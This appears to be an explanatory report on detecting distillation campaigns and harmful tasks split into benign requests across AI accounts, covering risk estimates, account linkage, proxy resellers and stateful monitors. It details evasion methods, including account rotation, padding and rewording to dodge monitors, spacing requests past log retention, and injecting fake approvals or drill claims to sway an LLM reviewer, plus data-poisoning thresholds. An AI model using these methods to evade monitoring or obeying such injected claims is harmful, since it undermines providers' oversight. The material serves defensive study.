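The evidence for a flattening curve comes from research on legitimate distillation, where about 1,000 well-chosen examples brought large gains and additional examples kept helping. Those gains are in test scores, so using them to estimate financial loss requires a further assumption. Losses could rise steeply around the point where the copy becomes good enough to win the provider's customers. If so, a cut in volume that kept the copy just below that point would prevent most of the loss.

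A deposit attack can have an even sharper threshold. In the experiments of Souly and colleagues, poisoning failed with 100 planted documents and worked with 250. If the same numbers held elsewhere, removing half of the planted documents would not stop an attack that used 1,000 and would be unnecessary against one that used 100, but it would leave an attack that used 200 with too few to work.

The attacker's reaction also matters. If the filter blocks half the requests, the attacker may send twice as many and get as many answers as before. An attacker limited to fewer requests can drop the least useful prompts first. Libon and colleagues include this choice of prompts in their threat model and treat everything the attacker does with the answers afterwards as free. They show why with a defence that distorts a model's answers to make them worse training material. The distorted answers often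 contained repetitive passages, and simply deleting these made the student model trained on them significantly more accurate.

The type of answer can matter more than the number of answers. *The Distillation Game* (2026) reports what a small Llama model learned from three commercial models. On a set of school-level maths problems, it scored under 1% without extra training and 3% after training on questions and final answers alone. It scored 52% to 55% when the training data also included the commercial models' reasoning. On a harder set the difference was much smaller, at 11% without the reasoning and 12% to 16% with it. An assessor should therefore draw separate curves for answers with and without reasoning, because withholding a model's reasoning may reduce the loss more than halving the traffic.

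### How uncertain the frequency is

The number of campaigns a year is usually the hardest part of the model to estimate, because attackers don't publish their failures and victims can report only the attacks they detect. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks and found little data on how many attackers there are or how often they try.

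Nine cybersecurity experts also estimated how AI would change one of these scenarios, a ransomware attack on a small company. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities, partly because probabilities can't exceed 100%. Language models were not an adequate substitute for the experts, because their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, although their estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average. The study advises against using its exact numbers for decisions, and an assessor should be at least as careful with estimates for a newer type of attack.

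The public record gives a rough minimum for the number of distillation campaigns per year. The US agencies' September advisory, which the government technology news site MeriTalk summarises, covers six companies since late 2024. One campaign each would be about three a year across all US providers. The true number is higher, because several of the companies ran more than one and others may have escaped detection.

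The count also depends on what the assessor treats as one campaign. In February Anthropic reported one campaign for each laboratory. An assessor could instead count each pool of accounts or each new target model, which would make $F$ several times larger for the same traffic. The register should therefore state a counting rule, such as "one coalition with one goal, until it has been inactive for 90 days". The loss figure has to follow the same rule, or the assessor will multiply the number of small campaigns by the loss from one large one.

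For composition, there may be no recorded cases at all. A provider can still set an upper limit if it knows how good its detection is. If campaigns arrive at random at a steady average rate, and monitoring detects a share $d$ of them, then a period of $T$ years without any detections is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate of up to about

$$\frac{3}{d\,T}$$

campaigns a year. Fernbrook's monitoring detected no real campaigns last year. The company had its own staff stage twelve, and monitoring caught two, so $d$ is about one sixth and the upper limit is 18 a year. With only twelve tests, $d$ could easily be half as large, which would double the limit. A provider that detected just 1% of campaigns could not rule out 300 a year, so an empty incident log means very little unless the provider has tested its detection.

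Fernbrook sets the lower end of the range at two campaigns, because outside investigators traced two malicious programs to its model last year. The range is then 2 to 18, with a middle value of 6. This is the geometric mean, three times the lower end and a third of the upper end, which suits an estimate that could be off by a multiple.

When no such evidence exists, the assessor has to ask experts. Murray and colleagues ask each expert for a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within the range. The experts work alone at first, then discuss their reasons and revise their figures. To test expert review, the researchers secretly changed three of the twelve probabilities in a model before sending it to a reviewer, who objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer and familiar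 types of cyberattack.

### The finished register entry

Fernbrook's assessor now has a range for each factor: 2 to 18 campaigns a year, a 40% to 90% chance of success, and a loss of $50,000 to $800,000 per success. The middle values are 6, 60% and $200,000, which multiply to $720,000 a year.

Multiplying the three lowest values gives $40,000, and multiplying the three highest gives about $13 million. That range is too wide because all three factors are unlikely to be at the same extreme. The usual solution is a *Monte Carlo simulation*, in which a computer repeatedly draws a random value for each factor, multiplies them, and records the spread of the results. If each range covers 90% of the likely values and the factors follow lognormal distributions (bell curves on a logarithmic scale), the assessor can also calculate the answer directly. The expected loss is between about $120,000 and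 $4.4 million a year with 90% probability, and averages $1.3 million. The average is higher than the median because a few very bad outcomes raise it.

The frequency and the loss account for about 95% of the spread. A more precise completion formula would hardly narrow the range, so Fernbrook would learn more from staging further attacks to test its detection or from studying what past victims lost.

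| Field | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | One request for file-handling code | One campaign to build a program that steals documents |
| Parts needed | Not recorded | Find, pack, upload, start automatically |
| Innocent users | Not recorded | Developers of photo organisers and upload tools for single parts; developers of backup software for all four |
| Identities and tries | Not recorded | Up to five tries per part, each from a new account |
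| Where the attacker pools answers | Not recorded | On the attacker's own computer, out of Fernbrook's sight |
| Frequency | 40,000 a day ("frequent") | 2 to 18 a year, middle value 6 |
| Chance of success | Not recorded | 40% to 90%, middle value 60% |
| Loss per success | None ("negligible") | $50,000 to $800,000, including victims' losses |
| Expected annual loss | $0 | $120,000 to $4.4 million, average $1.3 million |
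| Rating | Low | High |
| Decision | Accept the risk | Reduce the number of tries available to one attacker |
| Next review | In a year | In six months, or when a downloadable model can write the whole program |

Murray and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses in their method that also affect this entry. They treat the number of attackers as independent of the chance of success, although an easier attack probably attracts more people. Their ranges also describe uncertainty about average values, so the method tends to underestimate risks in which a few extreme cases cause most of the damage. They recommend modelling those cases separately, so Fernbrook would need another entry for thefts from targets such as hospitals or weapons manufacturers, where a single success could cost far more than $800,000.

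Fernbrook can also use the new entry to compare controls. Huwyler treats a control as something that reduces the frequency or size of losses, and a control against composition can reduce their frequency by lowering the chance of completion. If Fernbrook tightened its filter to allow 50% of requests for each part instead of 70%, an attacker with five tries per part would still get all four parts 88% of the time, and half of all innocent requests for these functions would fail. If it kept the present filter but could limit each attacker to two tries per part, the chance would fall to 69%, and with one try it would fall to 24%.

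On these figures, a limit of two tries would save Fernbrook and its customers' victims about $400,000 a year on average, and a limit of one try would save about $1 million. These are upper bounds, because they don't subtract the cost to innocent customers whose first request the filter wrongly blocked. The savings also depend on Fernbrook recognising when someone it has already blocked opens a new account.

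## Working out which requests come from the same actor

Requests don't reliably identify their sender, so a provider has to infer who sent them from shared details such as a payment card or network address. An attacker can vary each of these details with some effort or expense, and unrelated people can share any one of them for ordinary reasons.

### Signals that link requests

| Signal | How an attacker varies it | Innocent people it affects |
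|---|---|---|
| Account | Opens or buys more accounts | Staff who share a company account, or customers of an app built on the model |
| Payment instrument | Uses virtual or stolen cards | Employees with one company card, or families |
| Device | Sends requests from a server or a fresh virtual machine | People who share a computer, or staff with identical laptops |
| Network address | Rents addresses from a proxy service | Households, offices and mobile customers behind one address |
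| Timing | Adds random delays, which slow the campaign | Businesses whose automated jobs all start on the hour |
| Prompt structure | Has a small model reword each prompt | Users of the same app or template |
| Use relative to subscription | Buys more subscriptions and uses each one less | Heavy users, whom it puts under suspicion without linking them to anyone |

Accounts are the simplest signal, and Isak and Dressman's detector relies on them alone. They assume that the attacker keeps to one user ID, and leave payment cards, devices and network addresses to future work. But new accounts are cheap. Many websites require new users to pass a text-message check. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, in the year to July 2025 fraudsters paid an average of $0.26 to pass this check in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and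 $4.93 in Japan.

At the US price, verifying 25,000 accounts, about as many as Anthropic had counted in the Alibaba campaign by June, would cost $6,500, and verifying five would cost $1.30. These figures are rough because the index covers social and commercial platforms in general and some purchases fail. When the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, one large supplier's service worked 21% of the time and another's worked over 90% of the time. An attacker can also buy finished accounts. DomainTools' *Account Farmers and Sellers* lists a shop that advertises verified social media and email accounts for $2.10 to $40.

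A well-organised attacker varies several signals at once. Anthropic says Alibaba's pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used disposable email addresses, virtual cards and *residential proxies*, which route traffic through home internet connections. Other attackers are less careful. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods, which helped to expose them.

Network addresses are probably the most misleading signal. Many internet providers don't have enough addresses for all their customers, so they place hundreds or even thousands of customers behind one. Giotsas and Fayed, in *One IP address, many users*, studied the effect at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. Websites limited traffic from these shared addresses three times as often as traffic from other addresses, although on average a smaller share of the shared addresses' traffic came from bots (7% against 13%). This mostly affects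 developing regions, especially Africa, which received fewer addresses in the internet's early years. Cloudflare points out in another post that employees who connect through one company network have the same problem.

A provider can allow for shared addresses if it knows which ones they are. Giotsas and Fayed trained a classifier that separated shared addresses, proxies and single-subscriber addresses with 98% accuracy. They had to infer the correct labels from public records, so the true accuracy may be somewhat lower.

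Similar prompts can also come from unrelated users. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) examined 17 sets of standard instructions that the coding tools Claude Code, Cursor and OpenCode place before a user's own words. Each set opened with at least 1,559 tokens that anyone could reproduce exactly. Two unrelated programmers may therefore send the same several pages of text before their own questions, so a provider has to remove this shared text before comparing prompts.

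The ratio of use to subscription marks an account as suspicious without connecting it to any other. NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that providers monitor this ratio and look for new accounts that reach maximum use immediately. Resellers are likely to trigger this check, since they profit by dividing one flat-price subscription among many customers. However, the accounts through which Moonshot forwarded its customers' requests averaged only six exchanges a day, which wouldn't stand out on any plan.

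### How linkage goes wrong

When a provider misses a link, it splits one attacker's history into several. For composition, one missed link can hide the campaign. Suppose an attacker gets Fernbrook's four operations through four accounts, and Fernbrook has an 80% chance of connecting each of the other three accounts to the first. It connects all four only 51% of the time, because $0.8^3 \approx 0.51$. Otherwise, the attacker's history lacks at least one part of the program. Missed links matter less for extraction. A provider that connects 80% of a 5,000-account campaign still has 4,000 accounts in one group, and their combined volume reveals the campaign.

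The opposite error is to merge unrelated people into one history, which can create a campaign that nobody is running. Suppose 2% of Fernbrook's customers request each operation in a given month, and that one request tells us nothing about the others. The chance that a group of $m$ unrelated customers covers all four operations is

$$\left[1-0.98^m\right]^4.$$

| Customers merged into one history | Chance of a complete set in a month |
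|---|---|
| 1 | about 1 in 6 million |
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 57% |
| 300 | 99% |

The figure for one customer is too low, because a developer of backup software needs all four operations. But a monitor that treated each network address as one person would find all four coming from a large office's address almost every month.

Merging errors can also spread. If account A shares a card with B, and B shares a network address with C, a program that joins every linked pair will put all three in one group, even though A and C have nothing in common. One busy address can link thousands of accounts this way. To reduce these errors, the provider can give more weight to matches that strangers rarely share, such as a card number, or require two different kinds of match before joining two accounts, but either rule will also miss some genuine links.

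### How proxy resellers defeat linkage

Proxy resellers cause both errors at once. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes the trade. Account merchants register or acquire accounts in bulk, using phone numbers from specialist suppliers and sometimes stolen cards. The reseller's server forwards each customer's request through one of these accounts and returns the answer, so the provider receives the reseller's network address instead of the customer's. The reseller also spreads the load across its accounts and tries to replace each one before the provider flags it.

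In February, Anthropic reported that one such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. If a network of that size assigned each request to an account at random, five requests from one attacker would come from five different accounts 99.95% of the time. Each account's history would also contain other customers' requests.

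Resellers have a financial reason to rotate accounts less often. Providers charge less for text they have recently processed for the same customer, and Qian notes that frequent rotation loses this discount. Long coding sessions resend a great deal of text, so they are more likely to stay on one account. The discount on five short questions is so small that an attacker could ignore it.

Most people who use resellers are probably not attackers. Qian's examples include professors, students, individual developers and hobbyists who want models that are unavailable in China, often at a tenth of the official price. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) also attributes the market to regional restrictions and high prices, and notes that providers' terms prohibit reselling access. A provider can therefore close a reseller's accounts without proving that anyone misused them. But closing the accounts doesn't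 reveal which customers belonged to a campaign, and according to Qian, a replacement reseller can open within hours because the account suppliers and customers remain.

Anthropic tries to trace a pool of accounts to the organisation behind it instead of banning accounts one at a time. This works best when one organisation sends much of the traffic, as Alibaba did. Someone who bought only five answers through the same pool would be hard to pick out among its thousands of customers.

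The resale market has survived these measures. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested 20 services that were selling access to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 in November. Answers differed measurably from the official ones at seven of the ten cheap services and at two of the ten that charged the official price or more. Seven of 35 comparisons changed when the researchers repeated them, so the results were not very stable. One explanation for the differences is that some resellers secretly substitute a cheaper model, as Qian also reports. In that case the original provider has no record of the request.

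Legitimate intermediaries can hide users unintentionally. OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models, reports 10 million users. Sun, Cai and colleagues tested five freely available programs for running such a service, and none gave each customer a separate credential with the model provider by default. An intermediary with more than a hundred customers would also find this difficult with Claude, because Anthropic allows each organisation only 100 *workspaces*, the units it keeps separate from one another.

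*KeyPooling* addresses a different danger, that customers of one intermediary can learn what other customers have sent. It proposes that the intermediary attach to each request a label derived from the customer's verified identity. This label could also let a provider tell customers apart without learning their names, if the intermediary cooperates. An honest service might cooperate, but a reseller that exists to hide its customers would not.

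### Campaigns across several providers

A provider that links all of an actor's requests on its own service still sees only part of a campaign that uses several services, and that part looks like the work of a customer who needed nothing more. Using several companies' models isn't suspicious in itself, because many honest customers do it.

Distillers have automated this division of work. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies' advisory describes central systems that choose among providers partly by price and strip identifying details from requests. The advisory adds that the companies automatically switch routes when a provider blocks one. The provider may then see the traffic stop and wrongly conclude that the campaign is over.

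The same problem can arise with a single company's model. Anthropic says the reseller networks spread their requests across its own service and the third-party cloud platforms that also offer Claude. If a cloud company handles its own customers' registration and payment, Anthropic may have fewer signals for linking those requests to the rest. Nobody can piece such a campaign together unless the companies share some information.

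### What zero data retention removes

A provider can compare the content of requests over time only if it stores that content. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, or longer if the law requires it or the company needs them to prevent harm. The logs may contain prompts, answers and classifier results. OpenAI approves some business customers for *zero data retention*, which excludes their content from these logs.

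The provider can still check each of these customers' requests as it arrives, and presumably still knows who paid for it. But it can't compare today's prompt with last week's, search old traffic for a wording that has just turned out to matter, or reread the requests after a victim reports a malicious program. A stateful monitor therefore becomes stateless with respect to content, unless the provider's contract lets it keep some shorter record, such as a list of the functions it has supplied.

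A patient attacker can also get around a 30-day log by spacing out requests. If the attacker sends five requests eight days apart, the last arrives 32 days after the first, and the provider may have already deleted its record of the first.

In June, Anthropic decided that live checks were not enough for its most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It began keeping their prompts and answers for at least 30 days on every platform, and stopped offering zero data retention for them. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, the stated aims include catching misuse spread over several requests, detecting new attacks and reducing false alarms.

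### How banks add up split transactions

Banks have dealt with deliberate splitting for decades, and US law gives them more help than AI providers have. Under the Bank Secrecy Act and its regulations, a bank must report cash transactions above a threshold, which has long been $10,000. It must treat several transactions as one if it knows that they are by or on behalf of the same person and that they total more than the threshold in one business day. If a bank knows that one person made four $3,000 deposits at four branches on the same day, it must therefore count them as one deposit of $12,000. The rule also covers a customer who sends four friends to make the deposits, because they act on the customer's behalf. In an AI campaign, the access coalition would be the customer and its accounts would be the friends.

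Splitting transactions to avoid the report is also a crime, called *structuring*, even if the money was earned honestly. The offence isn't limited to one day or one bank, so it covers splitting that the daily total would miss.

Identity checks make this system workable. A US bank must collect each new customer's name, address, date of birth and an identification number, usually a taxpayer number, and verify who the customer is. When it reports a large cash transaction, it records who carried it out and for whom. The reports go to a single government office, where investigators can match the same person's transactions at different banks. AI providers have no common customer number and no central office that receives reports, and no law makes splitting a task an offence in itself.

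Qian reports that in April 2026 Anthropic began requiring some users to submit government photo identification and a live selfie. Anthropic says that signs of resale or use from an unsupported country can trigger an identity check, and that it bans accounts that fail. However, the person who passes the check may not be the person who sends the requests. Qian describes agents who recruit people in poorer countries to complete such checks, and cites a black market in which iris scans from Cambodia and Kenya, made for another identity system, sold for under $30. Her account relies partly on informal conversations, so it is better evidence that people can evade these checks than of how often they do. Banks have a similar problem with people who lend their accounts to criminals.

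Imperfect checks can still raise an attacker's costs. The University of Cambridge attributes the high prices of fake verifications in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and photo identification rules. Verifying 25,000 accounts would cost about $123,000 at the Japanese price, about 19 times the $6,500 it would cost at the American price. Verifying five accounts would cost only about $25 even at the Japanese price.

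Banking is also a better model for extraction than for composition. A provider could count similar answers as a bank counts cash, and ask who the customer is once the total passes a threshold. A composed program has no such total, and programmers routinely split large tasks into small ones as good practice, so a law against splitting would have to depend on the person's purpose, as the banking offence does. Even the banking offence has led to injustice. The US tax authority seized money that small businesses had earned legally but deposited in amounts below the reporting threshold, until Congress restricted such seizures in 2019.

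### The privacy objection

To link requests better, a provider has to know more about all its customers, almost all of whom are innocent. Critics can reasonably call this surveillance without suspicion. The objection is particularly strong for AI services because people ask them about their health, legal troubles and employers' plans. Linked requests also reveal more than separate ones. Someone who asks about morning nausea, then maternity pay, then the size of a car's back seat has disclosed a pregnancy without mentioning it. The same effect makes composition dangerous. Once a provider has such a record, hackers can steal it, courts can demand it, and the provider can find new uses for it.

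Strict checks may also push innocent people towards services that protect them less. Qian argues that each new restriction has created a business in evading it. Some resellers, like the intermediaries that supplied SenseTime's data, sell their customers' conversations.

A provider can look for patterns without people reading individual conversations. In Anthropic's Clio system, a model summarises conversations without identifying details and groups similar summaries for analysts to study. Qian reports that Clio found a network of automated accounts using similar prompts to produce search engine spam, which Anthropic then banned. This is good evidence that the method can find coordinated repetition. But to ban the accounts, Anthropic had to trace the group back to its members, so the analysis did not stay anonymous for them. Qian also points out that a harmful task leaves a much fainter pattern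 than spam if it is split into different innocent requests, each sent through a different reseller account.

Another reply is to keep data only briefly, but even 30 days was too long for many businesses. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that Anthropic gave way to their complaints less than three months after the June rule took effect. Despite that headline, Anthropic still requires 30 days for Fable 5.1, according to its *Turn on data retention for a Workspace*, unless it has authorised an exception, for example under a programme called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Customers in that programme keep the data on their own servers or with an approved cloud company, so Anthropic can no longer simply search it alongside everyone else's, as it must to link accounts.

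OpenAI chose to preserve zero data retention. *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data* (Willing, 2026) describes the company's Private Safety Processing, which is meant to monitor for risky activity while OpenAI discards customers' data immediately. OpenAI planned to start introducing it in September, together with a technical paper. For a distributed attack, it matters whether the system keeps any information from one request to the next, because a monitor that keeps none is stateless.

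A provider can also reserve retention and identity checks for its riskiest models, as Anthropic did in June. This spares most customers, and some evidence suggests that attackers avoid the protected models. Anthropic's September report covers misuse from December 2025 to August 2026, and only one case, of distillation, involved Fable or Mythos models. That is only weak support for the retention rule, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out only in June and Fable also has stronger filters than older models.

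Attackers who are blocked on one model may switch to another. When cybersecurity filters frustrated Zhipu's attempt to copy Fable's skills, Zhipu's staff switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another company's model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. Switching may be even less of a setback for an attacker who combines the results of benign requests, because an older model can often write a function that sorts files by date as well as the newest one can.

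## Adding up evidence across sessions

Once a provider has linked some requests, it has to judge what they add up to. A detector for this reads part of each request or answer, stores some of what it reads, and raises an alarm when its records meet a set condition.

*Recall* is the share of attacks that a detector flags, and *precision* is the share of its alarms that are real attacks. The *false positive rate* is the share of innocent requests, conversations or accounts that it flags. If a detector flags 80 of 100 attackers and 20 of 1,000 innocent customers, its recall and precision are both 80% and its false positive rate is 2%.

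### Rereading the conversation

The simplest stateful monitor rereads the whole conversation whenever a message arrives. This *sequential monitor* stores only the conversation, and raises an alarm when the judging model classifies the messages so far as adding up to a harmful task. One test set for this design is DecomposedHarm, with about 4,600 tasks. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *TwinGate* that DecomposedHarm keeps the parts of each task within one session.

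Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, split difficult hacking exercises into parts and had a small language model monitor the agents that carried them out. At modest false positive rates, the monitor caught nearly every attack when the parts shared one conversation. It caught about 20% when a coordinating agent gave each part to a new agent with an empty context.

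A provider can extend the design by rereading an account's recent requests instead of a single conversation. In their 2025 study of covert misuse, Brown and colleagues tried this with a window of fewer than 100 requests. It worked well when about half of an attacker's requests were harmful. An attacker could defeat it by adding many innocent requests to push the earlier harmful ones out of the window.

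Without reliable accounts, a monitor's window fills with requests from unrelated users. The TwinGate study ran a windowed monitor on mixed traffic with no user identities, and the monitor flagged more than 10% of benign requests.

### Clustering similar requests across accounts

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues designed their own monitor to find related requests whichever account they come from. It works in four steps:

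1. A standard monitor gives the current context (the request and the conversation so far) a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. Another model converts the context into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
3. The system compares this embedding with the centre of each existing cluster. It adds the context to the nearest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
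4. If the current score is fairly high, or the cluster has accumulated enough suspicion, a language model reads the request alongside the most suspicious earlier contexts and decides whether to refuse it.

The system measures how suspicious a cluster is by adding up the cluster's $k$ highest scores, then compares the total with a threshold. Suppose $k$ is 5 and the threshold is 2. Five contexts from five accounts, each with a score of 0.45, have a total of 2.25 and trigger a review, although the provider would have allowed each of them separately. The system removes duplicates before adding the scores, so one repeated message can't reach the threshold by itself.

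Comparing a request with a limited number of cluster centres is much faster than comparing it with every past conversation. The language model reviews only about 1% of requests, so the others take hardly any longer than with a standard monitor.

Brown and colleagues hid attacks in simulated traffic. With ten times as many benign conversations as harmful ones, the clustering monitor detected 81% to 87% of campaigns and refused a request in 2.4% to 3.1% of benign conversations. A standard monitor detected 75% at a similar false positive rate. With a hundred times as many benign conversations as harmful ones, the clustering monitor detected 66% of campaigns and the standard monitor detected 55%, both at a false positive rate of about 1.5%. A campaign counted as detected if the monitor refused any one of its harmful requests, so some detected attackers may still have obtained most of what they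 needed.

The standard monitor's 75% also shows that many of these attacks contained parts that looked suspicious individually. The clustering monitor adds up suspicion within each cluster, so a campaign whose parts are all benign on their own may never reach the threshold. The parts may not even share a cluster, since a request to search for files and a request to upload them have little in common.

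Six testers who knew how the monitor worked attacked it for two months, while Brown and colleagues improved it. The testers could scatter an attack over neighbouring clusters by renaming files or changing vocabulary, so the monitor now consults several related clusters. Ambiguous messages stayed in memory too long and caused false alarms. Some testers inserted fake approvals and classifier results to mislead the language model that reviews clusters, but the monitor still caught 82% of those sessions. It also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the testers reused variants of the same jailbreak under different user names.

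### Keeping only the most suspicious messages

A provider could instead give a language model everything that an account or agent has received. Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, found that this works less well than it sounds and proposed a compressed memory. The system ranks incoming messages and keeps only the 50 that seem most significant. A language model then compares those 50 with the agent's rules and decides whether an attack is under way.

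The test set, CSTM-Bench, comes in two versions with 54 scenarios each. In each version, 26 scenarios are attacks, 14 are ordinary work, and 14 are innocent work that resembles an attack, such as a long series of approvals followed by one more request. For the second version, a model made up to six attempts to reword suspicious sessions in the attacks so that a judge reading one session at a time would stop flagging them. The same Claude model was the judge in all three arrangements.

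| What the model reads | Attacks detected, original wording | Attacks detected, reworded | False alarms, ordinary work | False alarms, attack-like work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| The full log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| 50-message memory | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

Every log fitted easily into the model's context window, so the full-log reader did not fail for lack of space. Irrelevant text seems to have hurt its accuracy. On the reworded attacks, the memory beat the full log by only six scenarios, which is suggestive but could partly be luck. The model also gave one verdict per scenario after the messages had arrived, so the result doesn't show that it would have raised an alarm in time.

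Brown's 2025 study tested a similar memory that kept each user's 30 most suspicious requests and gave them to a larger model. As a result, the chance that the model would rank a random harmful case above a random innocent one rose from 0.71 to 0.86. Padding with innocent requests still raised the false positive rate considerably.

A system with a compressed memory has to decide what to keep before anyone knows what will matter. In composition, the part that completes a program may look no more suspicious than thousands of other requests, and the system may already have discarded it. An attacker can also send alarming decoys to take up space in the memory.

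Any detector that uses a language model to read an attacker's messages has a further weakness, because those messages can contain instructions to the detector. In some CSTM-Bench attacks, the attacker uses a final session to claim that the earlier ones were an authorised security drill and to ask the reviewer to withdraw the alarm. If the detector agrees, Azarafrooz counts the attack as missed.

### Matching requests by their apparent aim

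TwinGate works without accounts, payment data or any other sign of identity. It uses two small models, each of which converts every request into an embedding. The first model's embedding represents the request's literal meaning. Sun, Li and colleagues trained the second model on thousands of harmful tasks so that parts of the same task have similar embeddings even when their wording has little in common. They also trained it to keep the embeddings of benign requests away from those of harmful ones.

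TwinGate first checks whether a new request has nearly the same literal meaning as an earlier one. If so, it repeats the earlier decision. Otherwise, it blocks the new request if its apparent aim is close enough to that of at least one earlier request. It then stores the decision and the embeddings of the request's literal meaning and apparent aim.

The first part of an attack normally passes because the system has nothing to compare it with. TwinGate made its first block at the 2.65th request on average, after the attacker had received between one and two answers. It blocked at least one part of about 77% of harmful tasks and fewer than 0.2% of innocent requests. When it required three matching earlier requests instead of one, the share of harmful tasks with a blocked part fell to 51%.

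An automated attacker that could retry succeeded 99% of the time without TwinGate and 9% of the time with it. Its failed attempts stayed in the database and made later attempts easier to recognise. Paraphrasing every request raised its success rate to 16%, and writing evasive text with full knowledge of the model raised it to 18%.

These are strong results for a system that has no information about users, but Sun, Li and colleagues made the test traffic easier than real traffic in one respect by removing near-duplicates. On a real service, many programmers will already have asked for a function that sorts files by date. TwinGate's rule for repeated requests would extend their approval to an attacker who asks for the same thing. If the system finds no match and blocks the request because of its apparent aim, it may equally be blocking an unrelated user who needed only that one function.

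Memory is another limit. One processor held about six million past requests, which would fill in just under an hour at the roughly 1,700 requests a second the system could handle. The system can merge similar records to save space. Its accuracy held up when it kept 25% as many records as there were requests, but declined noticeably at 15% and severely at 10%. A larger database would help, but a patient attacker can always wait longer between requests.

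### Keeping an inventory of capabilities

Magnet, the detector that Isak and Dressman propose, records what a user has obtained rather than which messages looked suspicious. Experts first write a checklist for each type of attack. A phishing checklist might include a page that captures passwords, an email template and hosting instructions. After each session, a language model reads only the assistant's outputs and marks each item 1 if they supplied it and 0 if they didn't.

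Magnet combines these rows with a *logical OR*, which gives 1 if any of its inputs is 1. An item therefore enters the user's inventory as soon as one session supplies it, and it stays there. The alarm sounds when the inventory contains a preset fraction of the items on any checklist.

Suppose an attack needs five items, A to E, and the alarm sounds at 80%.

| Session | Items supplied (A B C D E) | Inventory afterwards | Share of checklist |
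|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 0 0 | 20% |
| 2 | 0 0 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 0 0 | 20% |
| 3 | 0 0 1 0 0 | 1 0 1 0 0 | 40% |
| 4 | 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 0 1 0 0 | 40% |
| 5 | 0 1 0 0 0 | 1 1 1 0 0 | 60% |
| 6 | 0 0 0 0 1 | 1 1 1 0 1 | 80%: alarm |

The unrelated second session and the repeated item in the fourth don't change the inventory, so an attacker can't remove evidence from it by adding padding or duplicates. With an 80% threshold, the alarm goes off while the attacker still lacks D. A 60% threshold would give an earlier warning but would also flag people who need A, B and C for innocent reasons. With a 100% threshold, the alarm would go off only after the attacker had everything.

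Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with two other detectors on 336 scenarios. One judged each session separately. The other was their own version of a compressed memory, which kept the 20 messages most similar to descriptions of the attacks. They summarised the results with the *F1 score*, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

The F1 score is high only if precision and recall are both high. Judging sessions separately gave 96.2% precision and 44.6% recall. Their ordinary average is about 70%, but the F1 score is only 61.0% because the detector missed more than half of the attacks.

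| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 score | Attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% | 75 | 3 |
| Compressed memory | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% | 121 | 7 |
| Magnet | about 95.5% | 75.0% | 84.0% | 126 | 6 |

Magnet's precision here is calculated from its recall and F1 score. The counts assume that half of the scenarios were attacks, because Isak and Dressman call the set balanced and a total of 168 attacks fits all the published percentages. By these counts, looking across sessions caught about 50 more attacks, while Magnet caught only five more than the compressed memory. The comparison is therefore good evidence for combining sessions, but weak evidence that an inventory is the best way to do it.

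The two designs differed more clearly in a test with duplicated messages, though not consistently. When the attacker repeated one session's messages 25 times, the compressed memory's recall fell from 59% to 43%, while Magnet's fell from 73% to 66%. But with 15 copies, the compressed memory had higher recall than Magnet, 71% against 62%. Duplicates can't remove anything from an OR, so the changes in Magnet's recall probably come from the language model that fills in the rows. Adding innocent sessions made little difference to any of the detectors, despite the claim in the paper's introduction that they weaken compressed memory.

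Magnet can detect only attacks that an expert has already broken into parts, and the study covered just two, phishing and an incendiary device. The study also relied on a single user ID and assumed that the attacker did not adapt to the detector. Its innocent scenarios came from ordinary ChatGPT conversations and failed attacks, and did not deliberately include people like Fernbrook's backup developers, who need every item for a legitimate product.

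An inventory that never shrinks also becomes less reliable with time. Suppose 1% of a customer's sessions supply any given item, either innocently or because the language model misreads the session. After 100 sessions, each item has a 63% chance of being in the customer's inventory. If the items are independent, the chance of having at least four of the five is about 40%. A provider could let items expire, but attackers could then wait for earlier items to expire before continuing.

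An inventory would be close to ideal if the provider knew exactly who was pooling the answers. Sun and colleagues describe a hypothetical monitor that has this knowledge and blocks only the request that would complete a forbidden task. In their model, it stops every attack and never blocks an innocent request. Real monitors have to infer who holds which answers, and every realistic design in the study failed against attackers whose identities could not be linked.

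### Tracking intent or tracking capability

Azarafrooz and the creators of Magnet disagree about which evidence a detector should use. Azarafrooz favours prompts, because an attacker's purpose often appears there before anything has happened. The argument rests on a theorem from information theory, the *data processing inequality*. If the attacker's goal $G$ affects the prompts $P$, and affects the results $O$ only through those prompts, then

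$$I(G;P) \ge I(G;O),$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. The results can't reveal more about the goal than the prompts already did.

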